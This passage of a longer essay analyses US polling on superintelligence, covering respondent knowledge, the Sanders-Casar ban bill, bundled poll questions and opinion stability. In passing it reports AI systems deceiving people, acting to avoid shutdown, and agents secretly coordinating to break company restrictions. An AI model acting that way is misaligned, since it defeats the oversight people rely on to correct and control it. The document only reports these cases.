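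The argument is stronger for superintelligence than for ordinary politics. Voters who can't name a senator have at least lived under a government, but nobody has lived with superhuman AI, and 44% of the respondents had used existing AI tools minimally or not at all. Fewer than half knew that AI can already deceive people. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults that same October and found that 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while only a third disagreed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) put three easy factual questions to 14,239 people in seven countries, such as whether they recognised Anthropic as an AI company, and only 23% got all three right. A critic can reasonably ask what it means for such a public to hold a view about machines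 that improve themselves, and whether people's answers come from anything more than films and the paragraph they have just read.

A later poll suggests that the paragraph describing superintelligence affected how many people gave an opinion. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters about a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, apparently without describing superintelligence. 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. On other questions in the poll about keeping AI under human control, 13% to 18% were not sure. In the 2025 survey, where people had read the description, at most about 4% seem to have been unsure. The polls differ in other ways, such as the "ambiguous" position offered in 2025. But a short description may well have made a fifth of the public confident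 enough to answer a question they would otherwise have been unsure about.

All this shows that many respondents knew little about AI, but not whether their mistakes made them more or less afraid of it. Caplan's argument holds only if the mistakes made people more fearful overall, and some of the most common ones tend to do the opposite. For example, someone who thinks AI can only follow instructions has less reason to worry about losing control of it.

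### Estimating what better-informed people would think

Researchers have a method for finding out which direction ignorance shifts people's opinions. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) describes work that equates people's interests with their "enlightened preferences", meaning what they would want if they were fully informed. For the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, the necessary information included what people would learn by living with the consequences of each choice.

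Nobody can observe such preferences, so researchers estimate them. Caplan gave a plain account of the procedure in a post at Econlib (2008). A survey tests people's factual knowledge, asks for their views on policy, and records their income, sex, party, race and so on. The researcher then fits an equation to the answers. A simple version is

Pr(support) = F(a + bK + cD + dKD)

where *K* is a person's score on the knowledge test, *D* stands for their background characteristics, and *F* is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term allows knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently, so that learning more might move the rich one way and the poor another. The researcher then raises everyone's *K* to the top score, leaves their *D* as it was, and averages the predictions. The difference between this average and the original poll result is the estimated effect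 of ignorance.

In Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan credits Althaus with a large body of evidence that people who know more about politics want different policies, even after adjusting for many other characteristics. Caplan reports that the political scientist Robert Erikson was respectful but unconvinced.

A crude version is possible with the 2025 survey. The pollsters asked whether AI could already do 16 things, such as recommend films, translate correctly, feel genuine emotions and run a successful company. They rated respondents' knowledge as high for 12 or more correct answers (24% of the sample), moderate for 8 to 11 (61%) and low for 7 or fewer (15%). The table gives each group's answers on superhuman AI.

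| | High | Moderate | Low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% | 66% |
| Not bought in | 72% | 64% | 49% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 13% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| Bought in | 13% | 15% | 23% | 16% |

The overall figure for extinction is the average of the three groups, weighted by size: 0.24 × 79 + 0.61 × 65 + 0.15 × 48 ≈ 66. If everyone answered as the high scorers did, it would rise to 79%, and the share not bought in would rise from 64% to 72%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the public would be more opposed to superhuman AI if it knew more.

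Even the low scorers opposed development by two to one, and people who had learned more about AI were more opposed. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that learning about AI would reverse the overall result.

### Whether the gap between the groups is real

This calculation doesn't account for background characteristics such as age and sex. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, while 36% of low scorers were under 35. Older people were also more likely to reject superhuman AI, so age rather than knowledge may explain part of the gap between the groups. Sex would have the opposite effect, since high scorers were slightly more likely to be men and opponents were more likely to be women. A full analysis would probably find an effect smaller than 8 points, though not necessarily zero.

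Carelessness could also produce a gap. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on a knowledge test, and their opinions will scatter across the answers. Such carelessness is common. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in a question about news sources, telling people to ignore the question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43.5% of their American respondents failed to do so. The 2025 test did little to single out careful people. If scoring depended only on whether respondents rightly said that AI "already can" do each thing, someone who answered all 16 items by coin toss would get 8 right on average and land in the moderate group 56% of the time.

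The ratings of benefits help to separate carelessness from a real difference in worry. If low scorers were careless, they should have been less likely to call anything a good reason for or against development. Averaged over the six benefits of superhuman AI, 62% of high scorers and 54% of low scorers saw a good reason to develop it. Averaged over the six risks, 75% and 50% saw a good reason not to. The gap is about three times as large for risks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why low scorers rated them differently.

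The wording of the risk question may have widened the gap between people who scored high and low on knowledge of AI. Respondents had to say whether each risk was a good or a bad "reason not to develop" the technology, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad one. Some of them may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others may have meant that extinction is bad, but the pollsters recorded them as rejecting it as a reason not to develop the technology. People who know little about AI also tend to have less education and may have misread the question more often. If so, they were more worried than they appeared, and the 31-point gap on extinction is too big. The question about development does not have this ambiguity, and the gap there was 23 points.

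The test itself is a more serious problem. Two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down. The pollsters were right to count these as correct, because AI systems had done both in experiments by 2025. But a person frightened of AI would believe both whether or not they had seen any evidence. Someone who gets both right needs only 10 of the other 14 answers to count as highly knowledgeable, instead of the 12 needed by someone who misses both. The test may therefore have put extra worried people in the highly knowledgeable group.

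This effect is limited because the test did not reward alarm in general. People who think AI can already do everything would have lost points for saying it has emotions or can run a company. Rescoring the test without the two suspect items would show how much they matter.

Lundgren and Tallberg tested knowledge differently, with three factual questions, and found a weaker link between knowledge and support for safety. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations that varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. A regulation was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety, and this preference was similar among people who answered all three questions correctly and those who didn't. The regulations covered AI in workplaces, policing and war,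 so the result may not carry over to superintelligence. Still, it is a reason to doubt that knowing more about AI makes people much keener on safety, and it doesn't support the idea that their caution comes from ignorance.

It would be more convincing to inform people and see whether they change their minds, as later surveys have tried to do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the risk. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates changed most among those who had known least about the subject. But people who attend such a talk, and start out at 50%, are not representative of the general public.

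### People who work with AI

The same survey complicates the idea that knowledge leads to caution, because people who did well on the test were more cautious but people who said they knew a lot were less so. Support for unrestricted development was highest among AI workers (52%), people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%), and other technology workers and daily users of AI (39% each). Low scorers on the test supported it at the same rate as these last two groups.

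Some self-described experts probably aren't experts. People in opt-in samples who say yes to almost anything may also say they are AI engineers. There can't have been many AI workers in a sample of 2,000 adults. If there were 60, the margin of error on their 52% would be nearly 13 points. People who earn their living from AI may also be reluctant to see it restricted, or using it every day may make it seem ordinary.

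Surveys also find that real specialists are more optimistic about AI than the public. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received usable answers in summer 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. 87% of them thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. When asked to say in their own words what worried them most, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use.

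The question asked for only one worry, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the people who know most are the least afraid of superintelligence. A researcher could think AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is certain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an earlier survey of researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that kind of survey because it treats researchers as able to predict things that nobody can. They also found that researchers and the public largely agreed about harms, both placing disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The two groups differed mostly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with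 36% of the British public.

In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments helps to explain the lack of concern. But it could equally be that people who are already worried read about the subject, and the 2025 knowledge test has the same problem. The response rate was 10% and the sample included a group of safety researchers recruited through a fellowship, so the survey is weak evidence about experts in general.

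Only 7% of Field's experts thought nobody should ever build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Another 42% said "eventually, but not soon", and 51% wanted it soon or as fast as possible. Experts are evidently less inclined than the public to say never, but they are almost evenly split on whether to build it soon.

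That split weakens the charge of ignorance. The essay *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues that political ignorance threatens democracy, but it accepts that supporting or opposing a policy is not in itself a sign of ignorance when well-informed people clearly disagree about its effects. Members of the public who want to hold off on superintelligence may know very little, but many well-informed people agree with them.

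### What a person needs to know in order to refuse

Nobody can meet Mansbridge's standard of full information about superintelligence. Nobody will know how it turns out until someone builds it, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from having chosen it. The practical question is how much information short of that standard is enough.

The 2025 respondents seem to have known enough to decline a risk to themselves. A passenger offered a seat on the first flight of a new kind of aircraft is entitled to refuse, and we would not call her decision uninformed because she can't explain how wings work. She needs to know roughly what the flight is, that the airline's own engineers disagree about whether the aircraft can land, and what she will miss by not going. Similarly, the respondents had read what superhuman AI would be able to do, that companies intended to build it, and that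 its supporters and critics disagreed about enormous benefits and extreme risks. They had also considered particular benefits, and 58% agreed that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to go ahead.

Nobody can decline superintelligence only for themselves, because keeping it from being built also keeps its possible cures from people who would have taken the risk. A person deciding for everyone ought to know more, including how likely the benefits are, how a delay would harm the sick, and whether a ban would hold if another country ignored it. The description covered none of these. This criticism applies most to the 30% who said "never", because they ruled out superhuman AI even if it turned out to be safe. Some of them may object to AI of any kind. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

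The 34% who gave conditional support needed to know the least. They only had to judge whether somebody should establish that superhuman AI would be safe before a company builds it, not whether it would be safe. Lupia and McCubbins had this kind of cue-taking in mind, and it works only if people choose sensible sources. Respondents as a whole put international scientific organisations and national regulators near the top when asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and technology companies fourth. Low scorers put technology companies first. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar difference. Their respondents who knew more about AI had a stronger preference for rules written by governments over rules written by technology firms, but about the same preference for safety. Knowledge of AI may therefore affect whose assurance of safety people would accept more than it affects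 whether they want proof of safety.

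## Two polls of September 2026: support for a ban bill and a wish to slow but not stop

The 2025 survey asked respondents about a technology rather than a particular law. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban that technology, and within about two weeks two polls had appeared that seem to conflict. The polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two thirds of voters backed the proposal, while CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Supporters and opponents of a ban can each quote one of the polls, but the same public could easily have given both results.

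### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. His proposal also does a good deal more than that. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released with the announcement, list these measures:

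- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models
- a cabinet-level agency to act as that regulator, monitor the most capable systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
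- a foreign policy of seeking a worldwide ban, through international agreements and export controls.

The sponsors unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help someone design a biological weapon. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

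The permanent ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors offered more than one. The definition in the summary includes any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This sets a much lower threshold than the usual definition, closer to what the 2025 survey called expert-level AI. Far fewer people in that survey permanently ruled out expert-level AI than ruled out superhuman AI.

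Axios notes that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it did, the lower bar might have meant that the permanent ban applied to a product people were already using.

Sanders described something narrower on social media that day, "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, mentions AI that surpasses human intelligence but adds systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Three weeks later, Cappelletti (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability,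 and did not mention systems that match it. Roll Call's wording was similar. Either the sponsors had narrowed the definition by then or the reporters shortened it. A voter could reasonably support the ban Sanders described on social media and oppose the one in his summary.

### The Data for Progress poll

Data for Progress, a progressive group, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and released the results on 9 September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, leaving about 7% who took neither side. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

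A random sample of 1,300 people has a margin of error of 2.7 points. The true margin is probably wider, but it would have to be far wider to erase a lead of 43 points. Even the 63% majority among Republicans looks fairly safe, since its margin would be roughly 4 points if about 500 of the respondents were Republicans.

Common Dreams paraphrases the question without quoting it, so it is less clear what those people said yes to. It reports that voters supported a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. It does not specify whether the pollsters named Sanders and Casar, whether they gave the case against the bill, or how they defined superintelligence.

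Naming the sponsors would probably have lowered support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats. The two parties were only 9 points apart, a small gap for a bill from one of the country's best-known left-wing politicians. This is weak evidence that respondents either didn't know whose bill it was or didn't care.

Leaving out the opposing arguments may have mattered less than one would expect. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on the six-month pause, support was about the same whether or not respondents read the critics' reply. However, that reply was short and mild, and nobody was proposing prison sentences for breaking the pause.

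The definition could make more difference. Common Dreams describes the programs the bill would ban as capable of surpassing human cognition and resisting attempts to shut them down. If respondents read something like that, they were judging AI that could resist being shut down, and their answers are little evidence of support for banning AI that only matches a lawyer at legal work.

The respondents could not have seen the bill itself, because its full text was still unreleased when Sanders announced it, and the sponsors did not unveil the legislation until two weeks after the poll came out. The 68% therefore supported an outline of the bill. Nobody had asked them about the provisions on precursor characteristics and approval before release, though they might have supported those too.

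The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll of likely voters found almost identical support, 69%, for the conditional prohibition, but only 9% disagreed and the rest were not sure. Opposition to the Sanders-Casar proposal was nearly three times as high, and far fewer people were unsure. Perhaps some people who had no view on a conditional prohibition objected once the ban was permanent and came with a pause. But different pollsters ran the two polls seven months apart, and a question that pushes people harder to choose would also produce fewer unsure answers and more opposition.

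### The CBS News poll and the pace of development

A CBS News poll published on 18 September supports a more moderate reading. Americans "want to slow development but not stop it", according to the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, the CBS News report on the poll. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and overall pessimism outweighed optimism.

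The headline leaves out the size of the minority that wanted to stop AI development altogether. If 60% chose to slow down and 5% to stop, an advocate of a permanent ban would have very little support for ending AI development. If the figures were 50% and 25%, the headline would still be accurate, but a quarter of the country would want to go further than most campaigners for a ban on superintelligence.

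Other polls confirm the part about slowing down. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, while 16% were not sure. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found 64% for too fast, 27% for about right and 8% for too slow. (This Sanders is a journalist, not the senator.)

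Both of those questions let people answer that they were content with the present pace. Leaving out that answer in 2023 seems to have made the public look much keener to slow down than it was, but this can't explain the 2026 majorities. The two polls also suggest how unsure people answer when pressed. The October results add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one of the three answers, yet the share saying "too fast" was only a point higher than in Pew's poll. The other two answers were together 14 points higher. Eight months of news between the polls may have changed opinions, but there is no sign that pressing unsure people for an answer inflates the number who say AI is moving too fast.

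"Too fast" is only a complaint about speed, and a legislator can't tell from it whether to respond with a tax, a licensing system or a ban. An earlier CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,500 adults, from March 2026, found that more people wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it, which is also very different from wanting to end its development.

The October poll suggests why people might prefer slowing to stopping. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting technological innovation, so at least three in ten must have rated both highly. For someone who wants both, slower development is a natural compromise, while stopping would mean giving up innovation.

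### How both results can be true

Pollsters call a question double-barrelled, or bundled, if it asks for one answer about several things. A yes-or-no question about a bill is nearly always bundled, since bills contain more than one measure. Respondents compare the whole bill with no bill, and may say yes because they like one part even though they dislike another.

This example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. Two pollsters survey the same 100 voters. One asks whether they support a bill with two parts, a temporary pause with safety rules and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The other asks whether AI development should speed up, stay at its present pace, slow down or stop.

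| What the voters want (invented) | Number | Answer on the bill | Answer on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause and rules, but no permanent ban | 55 | Support | Slow down |
| The permanent ban, but no pause | 5 | Support | Present pace |
| Both | 10 | Support | Stop |
| Neither | 25 | Oppose | Present pace or faster |
| Unsure | 5 | Unsure | Unsure |

In one poll, 70% support the bill, while in the other, 55% want AI development to slow down and only 10% want it to stop. Both results are accurate for the same 100 people. If a third poll asked about the permanent ban alone, only 15 of them would support it. The bill is more popular than the pause or the ban alone because it has the support of people who want only the pause as well as people who want only the ban.

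The example assumes that everyone who likes one part of the bill accepts the whole package, but some people don't. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the world may need a temporary pause lasting several years and that the United States certainly needs an AI agency. He still opposes the bill because its ban is permanent. If 30 of the 55 invented voters who want only the pause reacted as he did, support for the bill would fall from 70% to 40%. So bundling can hide support for a measure as well as exaggerate it. We can't tell from the 68% in the real poll how many people wanted superintelligence banned permanently.

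A simpler explanation reconciles the polls without assuming that anyone dislikes part of the bill. The CBS headline is about AI development in general, while the bill's permanent ban is about superintelligence. Someone could want medical AI to continue, companies to go more carefully, and superintelligence never to be built. That person would support the bill wholeheartedly and also want to slow AI development but not stop it. Sanders himself argued for slowing down when the bill came out, telling the Associated Press, "It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’". The CBS result is therefore evidence against the claim that the public wants to end AI development, but only weak evidence against a ban on superintelligence.

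It is hard to tell which explanation accounts for more of the 68%, but the 2025 survey gives some idea. The 64% who did not accept superhuman AI as things stood were split almost evenly between "never" and "only once it is safe". The bill's supporters may well have been split similarly, in which case about half would prefer a ban that ends when a condition is met.

A bundled poll question is realistic in one respect, because a legislature also finishes with a yes-or-no vote on a package. But legislators can first move to delete the parts they dislike, while a poll respondent who would vote for the bill with one amendment has to answer as if no amendment were possible.

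### What happens when a milder option is available

The pollster can partly make up for this by offering alternatives. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) presented three policies, two at a time, to 1,228 people recruited through web panels. It called the policies a ban, safety mandates and no regulation.

Its "ban" would have made it illegal to build AI systems larger than existing ones "for the time being", until further research proved that more powerful ones would be safe. This resembles the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill more than the permanent ban. Under safety mandates, companies could build more powerful systems but could release them only after a government board certified that the companies had dealt with extreme risks. With no regulation, the law would hold users responsible for illegal uses of AI and place no new duties on the companies that make it.

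| Choice offered | Ban | Safety mandates | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% | – | 18% | 34% |
| Ban or safety mandates | 20% | 58% | – | 22% |
| Safety mandates or no regulation | – | 73% | 7% | 20% |

In the same sitting, respondents preferred a ban by well over two to one on the first question and rejected one by nearly three to one on the second. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could therefore have reported that Americans supported a ban or that they opposed it, depending on the question. At least 28% of respondents, more than half of those who had chosen the ban, stopped choosing it when the alternative was safety mandates.

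The share of "not sure" answers was also lower when mandates were an option, at about a fifth, compared with a third when the choice was between a ban and no regulation. Some of the apparent indecision must have come from people who disliked both extremes and had no way to say so.

Safety mandates beat each of the other policies head-to-head, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. When no policy is everyone's favourite, a Condorcet winner is a reasonable candidate for what the group wants, because a majority of those who take a side prefer it to each rival. By that standard, the public in January 2025 preferred licensing to a ban, and a ban to leaving the companies alone.

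The wording probably raised support for the mandates somewhat. Their description mentioned protection against bioweapons and cyberattacks, while the ban's mentioned no specific danger. AI systems were also far weaker in January 2025 than in September 2026, so the public might now choose differently. Still, 28 points is a much bigger shift than the critics' arguments produced in the pause experiment. Pollsters will probably learn more about how firm support for a ban is by adding a milder option than by adding an argument against the ban.

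If supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill were as willing to switch to safety mandates as the people who chose the ban in 2025, offering them that option would reduce the bill's support from 68% to about 28%. This estimate is very rough, because the bill already includes a regulator that approves models before release, which gives its supporters less reason to switch than people whose only other choice was no regulation. The poll didn't offer the bill's supporters the same regulator without the permanent ban.

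An earlier AI Policy Institute survey shows how different the result can look when respondents are offered no alternative. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% of 1,118 voters agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, so a tendency to agree may have raised the 63%. Some people may also want to prevent superintelligence without halting all larger AI systems. Someone who sees safety mandates as the best way to prevent superintelligence could also agree with the statement and still reject a ban.

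### How opponents and sponsors use public opinion

The bill's critics mostly object to its costs and its scope, and the Data for Progress result offers little evidence on either. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". In the statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF adds that a ban in the United States would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

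The argument about China is probably the most politically effective of these, but it has only modest support in polls. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the October 2026 poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders rated competing with China as highly important. When the AI Policy Institute asked in January 2025 how the United States should keep its lead over China, 45% preferred restricting China's access to powerful AI and 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation at home. Neither poll included a question about whether the United States should pause if China carried on, which is the choice that worries ITIF. The sponsors want to seek an international ban, but according to Roll Call the domestic pause would take effect without one. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry and elsewhere objected to that.

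Free-market critics object more to the powers the bill would give the government. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) says the bill proposes comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

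Reason makes a good point that affects how to read the poll. The sponsors' press release cites OpenAI agents that secretly messaged each other and coordinated to break the company's restrictions as evidence that AI is dangerous now. If deceiving humans counts as a precursor characteristic, as Roll Call reports, the ban would seem to cover systems like these. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI doesn't rule this out, because the ban on precursor characteristics is separate from the pause. A voter who told Data for Progress that she wanted superintelligence prohibited may have been picturing a future machine, not the withdrawal of software she uses at work.

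Some people who share the sponsors' worries also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Cappelletti writes that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

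The sponsors have appealed to the public in fairly general terms. In the press release, Sanders says that the future of humanity cannot be left to a few technology oligarchs and that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". The release cites no poll. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that earlier in 2026 Sanders cited polling in which 97% of Americans wanted AI safety to be subject to rules. Nearly everyone can agree with that, including Marcus and Steinhauser, so it is not evidence of support for this bill. On the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, Representative Ro Khanna of California also said that Americans were deeply concerned about AI, but he called instead for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

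Sanders wanted other politicians to take up the subject before the midterm elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A candidate who did so could safely tell voters that most of them think AI is moving too fast, and that two thirds of likely voters preferred the outline of the Sanders-Casar bill to no bill.

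The candidate would have weaker evidence for claiming that the same voters had refused superintelligence permanently. The bill's ban has no end point, unlike the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so people who would accept a superintelligence shown to be safe would need a later Congress to repeal the ban before their consent could have any effect.

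## Repeated surveys from 2018 to 2026 and whether opinion is stable

Data for Progress polled likely voters on the Sanders-Casar bill in September 2026. Most had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it, but 93% took a side. Critics can fairly ask whether all of them really had an opinion, and whether they would give the same answer a few months later. To find out, pollsters have to repeat the question, ideally to the same people.

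### Answers from people with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people's survey answers can be unstable. Researchers at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. The pattern fits a small group having fixed opinions and everyone else answering more or less at random each time. Converse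 called such random answers non-attitudes.

For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. The researchers had made up the Act, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post repeated the experiment nationally in 1995 and found 24% for repeal and 19% against.

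John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives a kinder account of unstable answers. In his view, most people hold many half-formed and sometimes conflicting ideas about an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who hopes that AI will cure her father and fears that it will take her job may sound optimistic after a news story about medicine and gloomy after one about layoffs. Both answers draw on things she believes, though neither is a settled judgement. If Zaller is right, answers should shift with the news and with the questions asked just before. They should also divide by party once party leaders start to disagree in public, because people get many of their arguments from politicians they trust.

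Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public as a whole in *The Rational Public* (1992). They examined more than 1,000 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice since the 1930s, and the totals had not changed significantly on more than half of them. When a total did change, they could usually find an event or new information that made the change reasonable. This is compatible with Converse's findings, because a total can stay the same while many people change their answers in opposite directions.

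A legislator can therefore rely on a steady total to learn what the public prefers, even if many individuals change their answers. A claim that people have *refused* superintelligence also requires evidence that individuals' answers are stable, because someone who says no but would have said yes a month later has hardly made a decision.

### What random answers do to a majority

Of the likely voters who took a side on the Sanders-Casar bill, 73% supported it (68 out of 93). Suppose that 30% of them had no opinion and answered by tossing a coin. Half of those people, or 15% of the total, would have said yes. The rest of the support must have come from the other 70%, so the level of support among them was

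(0.73 − 0.15) / 0.70 ≈ 0.83

Removing the guesses raises support from 73% to 83%. Random answers pull every result towards an even split, so they can't create a large majority. At most 54% of the answers could have been random, because at that level everyone else would have had to support the bill for the total to reach 73%.

The poll is more misleading if people without an opinion tend to give the same answer. If 80% of them said yes, perhaps through acquiescence, support among the rest would be 70%. If all of them said yes, it would be 61%. For the bill to lack majority support among people with real opinions, at least 46% of all respondents would have to have said yes without having an opinion.

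Pollsters can detect random answers by asking the same people again. In the example, half of the 30% who answer at random would give the opposite answer the second time, so 15% of the sample would switch sides although nobody had changed their mind, and the total would still be 73%. People who say yes to everything would never switch, so repeating a question cannot expose acquiescence, and even a perfectly stable majority may contain a lot of it.

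### Support for developing AI since 2018

Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time. None of the main repeated surveys has a question about superintelligence, and the AIMS survey included its questions on banning smarter-than-human AI only once. Only opinion about AI in general can therefore be tracked.

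The earliest useful survey is by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who polled 2,000 US adults through YouGov in June 2018. Respondents first read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. After reading these, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. Opinion was more evenly divided on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it.

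That near-tie differs sharply from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, in which people who wanted expert-level AI stopped, or held back until it was safe, outnumbered those who accepted its development by more than three to one. But the 2025 question offered safety as a condition, and many of the 2018 supporters might have chosen that answer if it had been available, so we can't tell from these two surveys how much opinion changed.

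Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, adapted the 2018 question and asked it every week from 2020 to 2022. In 82 weeks, average support never fell below the midpoint of his seven-point scale. In April 2024 he resumed with a daily version, described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026). Each day a program recruits 11 new people from Prolific and asks how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

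On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Jones gives each average a margin of error of about 0.05, which looks too small for 330 people. The gap he reports between men and women, and its margin, imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which would make the margin for each average about 0.18. Even then, the drop of 0.53 is about twice the margin of error for the difference between the two averages.

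Jones fitted two straight lines to the series and found that support rose by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year from a peak of about 1.4. Elsewhere he describes a fall from 1.5 to 0.5 over 25 months, which fits the drop from the peak better than the drop from the start. He predicts that average support will reach almost exactly zero in December 2026.

Jones's question can't establish his conclusion that rapid progress in AI has not yet made Americans want a pause. Someone can sincerely support further development of AI and still want companies to pause until it is safe. In 2023, about half or more of the respondents to every version of the pause question wanted a pause.

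### Gallup, Quinnipiac, Pew and Annenberg

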